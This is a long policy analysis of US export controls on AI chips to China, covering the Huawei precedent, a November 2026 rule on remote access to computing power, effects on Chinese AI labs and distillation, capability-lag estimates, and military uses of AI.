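In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. Both companies designed the chips themselves and paid TSMC to make them. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but this had little effect, as CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains. American companies kept supplying Huawei with chips they made outside the United States. Huawei also replaced American chips with its own designs, which foreign factories made on American machines.

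BIS closed these routes in two steps. In May 2020 it extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, using American technology. Huawei could still buy other companies' foreign-made chips, and it built up an enormous stockpile before BIS restricted those too in August 2020.

Huawei made its stockpile last longer by giving up parts of its business. It sold Honor, which made up most of its consumer phone business, and also its line of servers with Intel processors. It saved the remaining chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year, 88 percent fewer. Its total revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. The sale of Honor accounts for part of both declines, though Huawei sold it largely because of the chip shortage.

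Huawei returned to 5G phones on August 29, 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, three years after the second rule. SMIC made the phone's 7-nanometre processor, using a process it had been developing since at least early 2020. The phone still relied on foreign technology. Its memory came from SK Hynix, which had stopped doing business with Huawei, and people in the industry told CSIS that Huawei had probably designed the processor with pirated American software. Analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, a quarter of its 2019 sales.

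Even this cutoff was incomplete. Between November 2020 and April 2021, US officials approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for companies supplying Huawei. The loss was still severe because a phone maker, unlike a cloud company, sells every chip it buys, so it has to sell fewer phones once its stock runs low.

### The terms of the November 2026 rule

The rule covers data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The same applies to companies from Macau, and from Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

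12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that with newer chips, it takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s to reach the limit. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s, that deal, small by the industry's standards, would be about seven times the limit. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice the new limit every year without a licence.

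A supplier needs a licence if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its chips are going to such a data centre. It has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the requirement also applies when the data centre trains or supplies models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by paying a foreign firm to do the training.

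A sudden loss is possible because the rule also applies to chips already in place. BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a new transfer, which needs its own licence. A Malaysian operator that bought chips legally for European customers would therefore need a licence before renting them to ByteDance. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS guidance of December 1 set the deadline at February 17, 2027, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

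BIS will decide applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule gives no criteria. A slow decision could hurt a tenant as much as a refusal, because an operator without a licence on February 17 is supposed to stop the service. BIS can refuse to let the operator of a data centre in Malaysia have any more American chips, though it can't switch the data centre off.

The rule's legal basis is shaky. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also backed a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The law firm also points out that the rule doesn't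 identify which prohibition an existing operator would break by continuing to operate without a licence.

BIS now says that some of these rentals were illegal all along, because the October 2023 rule required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. This could affect operators that rented a whole building to one Chinese tenant. BIS has asked companies in breach to report themselves.

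Two other parts of the rule restrict new supply. One requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says there is an exception for American-owned buyers, which depends on monthly reports to BIS. The other makes it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Xiaomi's position is the closest to Huawei's in 2020, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually.

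### What the rule leaves uncovered

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are also exempt. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could still matter a great deal, because ByteDance runs TikTok and is probably the largest Chinese tenant in Johor. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and an inspector would have trouble telling from outside which they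 were doing. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

A company could also stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many separate data centres. This wouldn't help much with training a large model, because BIS adds together data centres that share work, but it could be enough for running finished models.

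### How much delay would the rule cause?

ChinaTalk modelled how many months the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of computing power. The model covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, in China or abroad, and rented chips make up about a third of the computing power in those clusters.

In the model, each 10% of rented computing power that the rule actually stops delays Chinese companies by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. Stopping a fifth of it would delay them by a little over two months, and stopping four-fifths would delay them by about nine. The six months in the title of ChinaTalk's analysis would correspond to stopping somewhat more than half.

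A simple calculation gives a similar result. If Chinese companies lost the whole third at once, they would need 1.5 times their remaining computing power to get back to where they were. At the growth rates of 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold a year estimated earlier for China, that would take:

12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(1.7) ≈ 9 months

12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.1) ≈ 7 months

ChinaTalk's figures imply a delay of about a year for a complete stop. The longer delay makes sense because a fully enforced rule would also prevent new rentals, and the Institute for Progress had expected those to nearly triple rented computing power by the end of 2027.

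About half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about how much the rule will reduce renting. As written, the rule covers nearly all the large rented clusters ChinaTalk knows of. But BIS might approve many of the applications or read the recommender exemption broadly, and Chinese companies might rent through intermediaries that hide the real customer. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, so that would work only if BIS failed to notice.

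The politics make enforcement even harder to predict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling an earlier crackdown on chip diversion. BIS released the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in a scandal that involved a former Megaspeed executive. A week later Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, which ChinaTalk attributes to pressure from President Trump. But two days after Huang's return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. This suggests that the department had not given up on enforcement.

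### The first consequences

Suppliers and banks reacted before BIS had refused anyone a licence. In late November Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story carried by CNA, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. People familiar with the matter did not know whether the halt was temporary. Banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project in which Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, would provide computing power to ByteDance. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

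All of these are losses of future computing power. None of the reports describes an operator switching off a cluster that a Chinese company was using. In early December the deadline was still more than two months away, so there was little reason to expect a shutoff yet.

Tencent and Alibaba were among the first Chinese companies to comment, because both reported earnings in the week of the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of Hunyuan, the company's main AI model, would now take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). But Tencent expected little harm to its cloud revenue, because its cloud business mainly runs finished models and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips for that.

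Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the company's products and services in 2027. Wu suggested growth in cloud revenue, which was 53 percent in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before recovering by 2028. Both companies have an incentive to reassure investors, so their statements about slower training and growth are more persuasive than their confidence about the rest.

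The evidence from smaller companies is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes Reuters sources who attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The delay had begun by the time the new rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of it. But one source said the rule could push the release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

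Moonshot is a better test, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations said that if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, it would expect the usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. Both forecasts come from this one anonymous source. Moonshot has been looking for more computing power in Europe. Suppliers don't need the new country licences to send chips there, but the 12 million TPP limit still applies.

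Companies that only build applications on top of existing models have noticed little effect so far. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need the most powerful chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

### Stockpiles and substitutes

Tencent's experience suggests that a stockpile reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* reported that Lau said in May 2025 that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. Eighteen months later, Lau expected the next model to take longer, even though Tencent had kept buying. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reported that Tencent made 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion)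 of capital investments in the three months to September 2026, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. Some of that may have been stockpiling ahead of the rule.

Beijing controls the largest reserve, the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies lost access to all the chips they rent abroad, Beijing could replace about half of the lost computing power by letting these H200s into mainland China.

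It is much less certain whether Chinese chips can replace the rented ones for training. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). AFP says DeepSeek is now reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. This conflicts with the Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants its large new Huawei cluster only for inference, unless DeepSeek is training the models on other Huawei chips.

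Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, 2026). Wu told investors these chips can handle even very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has an interest in praising them. But even if the chips are as good as Wu says, there are not enough of them yet. Wu expects production to increase in 2027 or 2028, and has said Alibaba's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

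Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That would make another sudden cutoff less dangerous. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean China would have enough chips, because the share would also reach 90 percent if foreign supply fell far enough.

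Even if China lost all its rented chips, the drop in its total computing power would probably be temporary. The Institute for Progress figures imply that China had about 3.6 million H100e without rentals in October 2026 and would have 6 million by the end of 2027. At that pace, it would pass the October total including rentals, 4.6 million, in about May 2027. So if every rented cluster disappeared on February 17, Chinese companies would return to their October 2026 level about three months later. They would still lose the growth they had expected in those months, and their capacity to train the most advanced models would take longer to recover.

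A small laboratory may not have that long. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the financial services firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". A Shanghai investor also worried that engineers without chips would change jobs or leave the country. Huawei survived its three years on a huge stockpile and a network equipment business that still made money, and Moonshot has nothing comparable.

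## How long before less computing power shows in Chinese AI models?

Erich Grunewald estimates that a change in the chip rules takes about two years to affect Chinese AI models, and a change in the equipment rules about five. The effect on models so far looks small. On standard tests, Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, roughly half the gap the Institute for Progress (IFP) would expect from the difference in computing power. Chinese companies probably make up part of the difference by training on the answers of American models, though it is unclear how much there is to make up. The chip shortage has shown more clearly in slow and limited service than in test scores.

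### From a rule to a weaker model

When a new chip rule comes out, companies first use their stockpiles and the chips they have already ordered. Grunewald estimates that buying and installing a new batch of chips then takes 6 to 12 months, and developing a model on them takes another 6 to 18. The total is 12 to 30 months, which Grunewald rounds to one or two years. Releasing the model adds little time in China. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best ones in-house for months. A rule affects inference sooner than it affects new models, because new chips can serve users as soon as they are running.

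Equipment rules take longer because they first have to reduce the supply of chips, which takes at least a year and a half to two years. The smaller supply then takes another one or two years to show in the models, for a total of two and a half to four years. Stockpiled machines lengthen that towards Grunewald's estimate of five years. The 2019 ban on EUV machines fits this reasonably well, since Grunewald thinks its effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023. Controls on memory and chip-design software probably fall between the two.

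Grunewald was answering a critic who argued that chip policy comes too late if AI advances very fast and hardly matters if it advances slowly. In the slow case, the critic argued, chips will reach whoever can earn the most from them, much as sanctioned Russian oil still reaches buyers, and countries will benefit from using AI rather than from making chips. The critic accepted Grunewald's estimates that chip rules made in 2025 would start to work in 2027 and equipment rules in about 2030. But the critic replied that many people who worry about this race expect the decisive advances by 2029 or 2030, and for them an equipment rule that starts to work in 2030 is nearly useless. That seems a fair reply about equipment, but it is much weaker against chip rules, which the critic later conceded probably do matter.

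By Grunewald's timetable, the effects of the October 2023 rule should have shown in Chinese models by about the end of 2025. But Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind the best American ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Either computing power matters less than Grunewald assumed, or the rule reduced China's supply of it less than Washington intended.

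### What DeepSeek's V3 showed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Nvidia's market value then fell by almost $600 billion in one day, as 80,000 Hours recounts, largely because DeepSeek said training had cost under $6 million.

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 57 days, and priced each hour at an assumed rent of $2:

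2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure is the cost of the final training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it doesn't include the price of the chips either. At the average H100 price in 2024, 2,048 chips would have cost about $58 million, ten times the advertised figure. Experiments are also a large omission because they use most of the computing power that AI companies buy, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

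R1's training was still impressively efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10^24 operations, and speculates that OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivalled, took 4 × 10^25. According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were "genuinely new".

V3 is poor evidence about the 2023 rule, though. It came out 14 months after that rule, but DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rule had allowed. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim blames errors in the 2022 limits for DeepSeek's rise. The training cluster also used less than 2 percent of the roughly 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies bought legally, so even a severe national shortage would not have prevented this one run.

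DeepSeek's V3 report named the chips used to train the model, but its V4 report does not. US officials say the company trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After a failed attempt in 2025, DeepSeek is reportedly training on Huawei's Ascend chips again and rewriting its software for them, but it is not yet clear whether they can replace Nvidia's for training a leading model.

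### Why IFP expected a lag of 13 months

The capability lag is how many months later China's best models reach a given score than America's do. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of 37 tests on a single scale. The best models gained about 15 points a year on that scale from April 2024, so a model eight points behind the leaders is a little over six months behind. Epoch AI found that every leader on the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

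IFP started from the roughly 16-fold American advantage in computing power for training. From the way capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, it calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months

Judging by national totals, China's computing power lags America's by about two years. Its models' capabilities should lag by less, because a Chinese company with the computing power that American companies had two years ago can use today's training methods.

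IFP then estimated that distillation makes up 6.5 of the 13 months, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models. At 3.25 months per doubling, 6.5 months equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

How much distillation has to explain depends heavily on the inputs. The table applies IFP's 3.25 months per doubling to three published ratios. For the actual lag, it uses both 80,000 Hours' figure of 6.5 months and the nine months that ChinaTalk prefers because American companies hold back their newest models.

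| American advantage | Expected lag (months) | Unexplained if the lag is 6.5 | Unexplained if the lag is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 | 6.5 | 4 |

Dan Wang uses the 7-to-1 ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, together with a lag of six to nine months. With those numbers, there is hardly a puzzle. The 16-to-1 ratio is better for this purpose because it refers to training, but it is less certain, and IFP itself used 10 to 1 in an August 2026 report. IFP said there that stopping distillation might add about seven months to an eight-month lead, for a total of 15 months from a smaller advantage. It took the seven months from an American industry estimate, so the two calculations are not really checks on each other.

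### What distillation can do

American companies now use more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of computing power because most attempts teach it little. In distillation, a company collects finished solutions from someone else's model and trains its own to produce similar ones. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

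Distillation can't pass all of a large model's ability to a small one. R1 uses 37 billion of its learned numbers for each piece of text and scores 97.3 percent on a mathematics test called MATH. Epoch AI notes that a distilled model with 32 billion learned numbers scored 94.3 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the scores fell more steeply, from 71.5 to 62.1 to 33.8 percent. So a company needs enough computing power to train a fairly large model to get the full benefit of distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed by several times, but not by ten times. IFP's fourfold estimate fits that, although both rely on the same R1 experiments.

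In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He thought the larger collections by MiniMax and Moonshot, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words) in all, could meaningfully improve a model. But he doubted that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, was crucial or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. A model also has to learn from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and another company's model can't supply those.

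The amounts have grown since Lambert wrote. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, 11 times the February figure. Alibaba collected 151 million of them. This weakens Lambert's argument about quantity but not his point about reinforcement learning.

Several of China's leading AI companies deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same defence. Distillation is indeed common, and American companies routinely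 distil their own models, but that doesn't show how much Chinese companies gain from it.

Some independent evidence suggests that they have done it. The Jamestown Foundation describes tests by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. This doesn't prove deliberate copying, since a model can pick up such phrases from chatbot answers posted online.

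Chinese developers distil for different reasons. The newsletter Interconnected argues that independent start-ups do it because they lack good data, while companies such as Alibaba have plenty from their other businesses. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distilling too, which makes that distinction look doubtful. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* blamed shortages of both chips and data.

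### Other explanations for the small lag

Followers can copy leading companies' methods as well as their models' answers. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some of them with several times less computing power. ChinaTalk adds that a company that waits can buy the same training exercises and datasets for perhaps a tenth of the price. These advantages probably help followers, and may explain some of what IFP credits to distillation. But Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them much of the research.

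Better algorithms are a weaker explanation for the small lag. Chinese companies do work hard at efficiency. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers, and Chan told a House committee that Chinese companies put more of their research into efficiency largely out of necessity. But they publish many of their methods, and American companies can use them too. If both sides become twice as efficient, the ratio between them stays the same. Algorithms could explain the small lag only if Chinese companies kept their better ones secret or found them faster than American rivals, who can run many more experiments.

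Some Chinese models may also look better on tests than they are. Lambert says the way Chinese companies approach benchmarks makes their models appear a little closer to American ones than they are, and a White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models only appear comparable on "select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. The best check is a test that the developer didn't choose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American and British government evaluators judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be about six months behind American models in cybersecurity, although Moonshot had called it comparable to the best of them. That is close to the lag on public tests, so inflated scores probably make the lag look only a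 month or two shorter than it is.

A more basic problem is that these tests measure one copy of a model, so they don't show that an American company can run ten times as many copies. Heim compares computing power to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one excellent product, but can't make it in large numbers or develop many others at the same time.

Distillation probably accounts for a few months of the difference, and low-cost imitation for some of the rest. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is possible but seems to be in the upper part of the range.

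### Where a shortage shows first

Chinese companies have run short of chips first when serving users. A training run ends after a few months, and a company can set aside its best chips for it. Inference, which is running the model for users, needs chips all the time, and more of them when a model becomes popular. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which quickly topped several rankings. A few days later the company admitted to users that the model was very slow. DeepSeek delayed a launch to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. In 2026 DeepSeek said that it couldn't offer V4 Pro, its larger V4 model, to most customers because it lacked the chips.

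Mint's article suggests this is one reason Chinese companies give their models away. If DeepSeek can't get enough Nvidia chips, an American hosting company that has them can run DeepSeek's model instead. The model reaches users, but DeepSeek earns little from them.

A shortage of experiments is harder to see from outside. It should show up later, as fewer new methods and less frequent new models. The complaints from DeepSeek and Tencent fit this, as does a remark by Tang Jie of Zhipu that the truth may be that the gap with America "is actually widening". Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's admissions are more convincing, because a company gains little by telling customers that its service is slow or unavailable.

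A shortage of computing power should affect the largest training runs last, and the data show China falling behind gradually. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as described in The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says*, found that the computing power used to train China's ten largest language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year elsewhere since 2018. If both rates held for three years, the ratio of computing power elsewhere to China's would grow 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's more recent data show that the gap in training computing power has widened, "though not dramatically".

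### Have the controls failed, or do they work slowly?

Critics of the controls can point to four years in which Chinese models stayed close to US ones. ITIF (2024) already called the controls counterproductive in August 2024. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed on tests by a record low of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the lag at two or three months. Few other estimates are that low, but there is little sign that the lag widened before the autumn of 2026.

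Chinese models may seem to be catching up partly because the frontier is advancing faster. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by an average of four months and by eight ECI points. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, eight points would have been a lag of more than six months. If American models improve faster, the same gap in ability takes fewer months to cross, so the lag in months can shrink even if the gap in ability does not.

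Defenders of the controls argue that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones by getting around the rules. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter rules, attributes their progress to export loopholes and distillation. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of mid-2026, supports this view. The White House says Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand and used data taken from American models. If so, the model shows that the rules left a large opening, but it is weak evidence of how well a company could do without American chips. Chinese companies are short of computing power partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money to spend, as Chan (2026) told the committee.

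IFP's figures also imply slow effects. If recent growth rates held, America's overall advantage in computing power would grow from 6.7 to 1 in 2026 to 16 to 1 in 2028, which is one and a quarter doublings. If the advantage in training grew in proportion, Chinese models' lag would increase by only about four months, at 3.25 months per doubling. The lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, mostly because companies release models at irregular times. A real four-month change would therefore be hard to tell from noise until several generations of models had confirmed it.

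Models trained in 2027 and 2028 should provide better evidence of the controls' effect than any released so far. If American computing power pulls further ahead, critics of the controls will have a strong case if Chinese models still trail by about seven months at the end of 2028 on tests their developers haven't seen, and defenders will have one if the lag grows to a year. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag might already be moving towards nine months. The best American model scored 65 on one index and the best Chinese model 47, but the index had just changed its method and the American models were new.

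Even a clear change could be hard to attribute, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at almost the same time as BIS restricted rentals. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find workarounds. Coding will be the hardest skill to protect, because the model has to send its code and commands to the customer's computer.

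ByteDance may help to separate the effects of computing power and distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because a company that copies Claude can at best get closer to it, never overtake it. If ByteDance keeps to the ban and loses the chips it rents in Malaysia, slower progress in its models would point to a lack of computing power. If it keeps pace while companies that relied on Claude fall behind, distillation probably mattered more.

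## What would a gradual gap mean for military power and the risk of conflict?

A widening gap in computing power would leave most of China's existing weapons unaffected, because they run on ordinary chips. It would matter more for military work that needs the most capable AI models, or many copies of them, but estimates of how much more are largely forecasts. Even a slow decline may be dangerous if a government can see it coming. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after an oil embargo, long before its oil ran out, although the chip controls differ from that embargo in most respects.

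### What the Chinese military buys

Weapons in service with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, mostly use 45- and 28-nanometre chips, according to an analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*. Manoj Harjani, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, says that most existing military uses outside AI don't need chips finer than 10 nanometres. *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, judged that tighter controls were unlikely to affect Chinese innovation in missiles and space technology.

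The PLA and the institutes around it want restricted AI chips, but the public orders are mostly small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found 56 such chips in about six months of contracts. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform, and a maritime university sought two A800s for remote control of a container terminal. These buyers are not PLA units, though some have ties to the defence industry. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

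Not all the orders are this small. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular AI chip. The A100 appears in 177 and the H100 in 58. The largest contract was for a cluster of 474 servers, which the National University of Defense Technology bought for about $55 million. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so if all of these were H100s:

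474 × 8 = 3,792 H100e

That would be less than 0.1 percent of the 4.6 million H100e that Chinese companies could use in October 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because $116,000 per server is too little to buy eight H100s.

A national shortfall therefore would not necessarily affect the military. If Beijing set aside 1 percent of China's computing power for the PLA, the PLA would have 46,000 H100e, at least twelve times as much as in that cluster. The controls do cause some trouble, including failed tenders, supplier shortages and a growing use of shell companies, according to WireScreen. One logistics unit got around the problem by paying about $2.8 million for computing time in a commercial data centre, so the military did not need any chips delivered.

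The PLA can also increasingly use Chinese chips. An earlier study by Georgetown University's CSET found no public orders by PLA units for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers. By October 2025, a Reuters review of tenders and patents, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found that PLA affiliates were seeking and using Huawei chips. According to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, Nvidia says China has "more than enough" domestic chips for its military. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but it is probably true for orders of this size.

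These records are good evidence that PLA units want American chips and get some of them, but poor evidence of how many they get. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public tenders.

### Uses that need the best models, or many copies

Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that a chip shortage would affect only some military uses of AI. Combining data from many sensors, running large language models and advising commanders all require advanced chips, but computer vision, such as software that recognises a ship in a drone's camera feed, often doesn't. Bresnick thinks the PLA may be especially interested in AI that advises commanders because Chinese strategists distrust their own inexperienced officers.

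For these uses, a shortage would affect the PLA mainly through the companies that supply its models. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA had requested DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and control groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, the models the PLA buys from Chinese companies will be at least that far behind.

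Nobody has shown how much a seven-month lead would help in a war. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks, citing Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. This is plausible for hacking, which the model does itself, but much less so for weapons, which engineers have to redesign and soldiers have to learn to use. The PLA's requests also suggest that its use of AI is at an early stage. Many have small budgets and short deadlines, which Bresnick reads as an attempt to find out cheaply what works.

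The number of copies could matter more than the quality of any one model. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that AI in military operations needs continuous inference at scale, and that adapting a general model to a task such as target recognition takes repeated experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. With equally good models, the United States could then run about nine times as many AI workers, including in the military. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the ratio for everything else would be larger:

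(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

Parrack concludes that America could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion assumes that the number of AI workers limits what each side can do. That may become true of cyber operations, where both sides could use almost unlimited labour, but a navy short of missiles gains little from having nine times as many AI planners. The ratio also compares whole economies, and China could give its military a larger share of its AI workers than America does.

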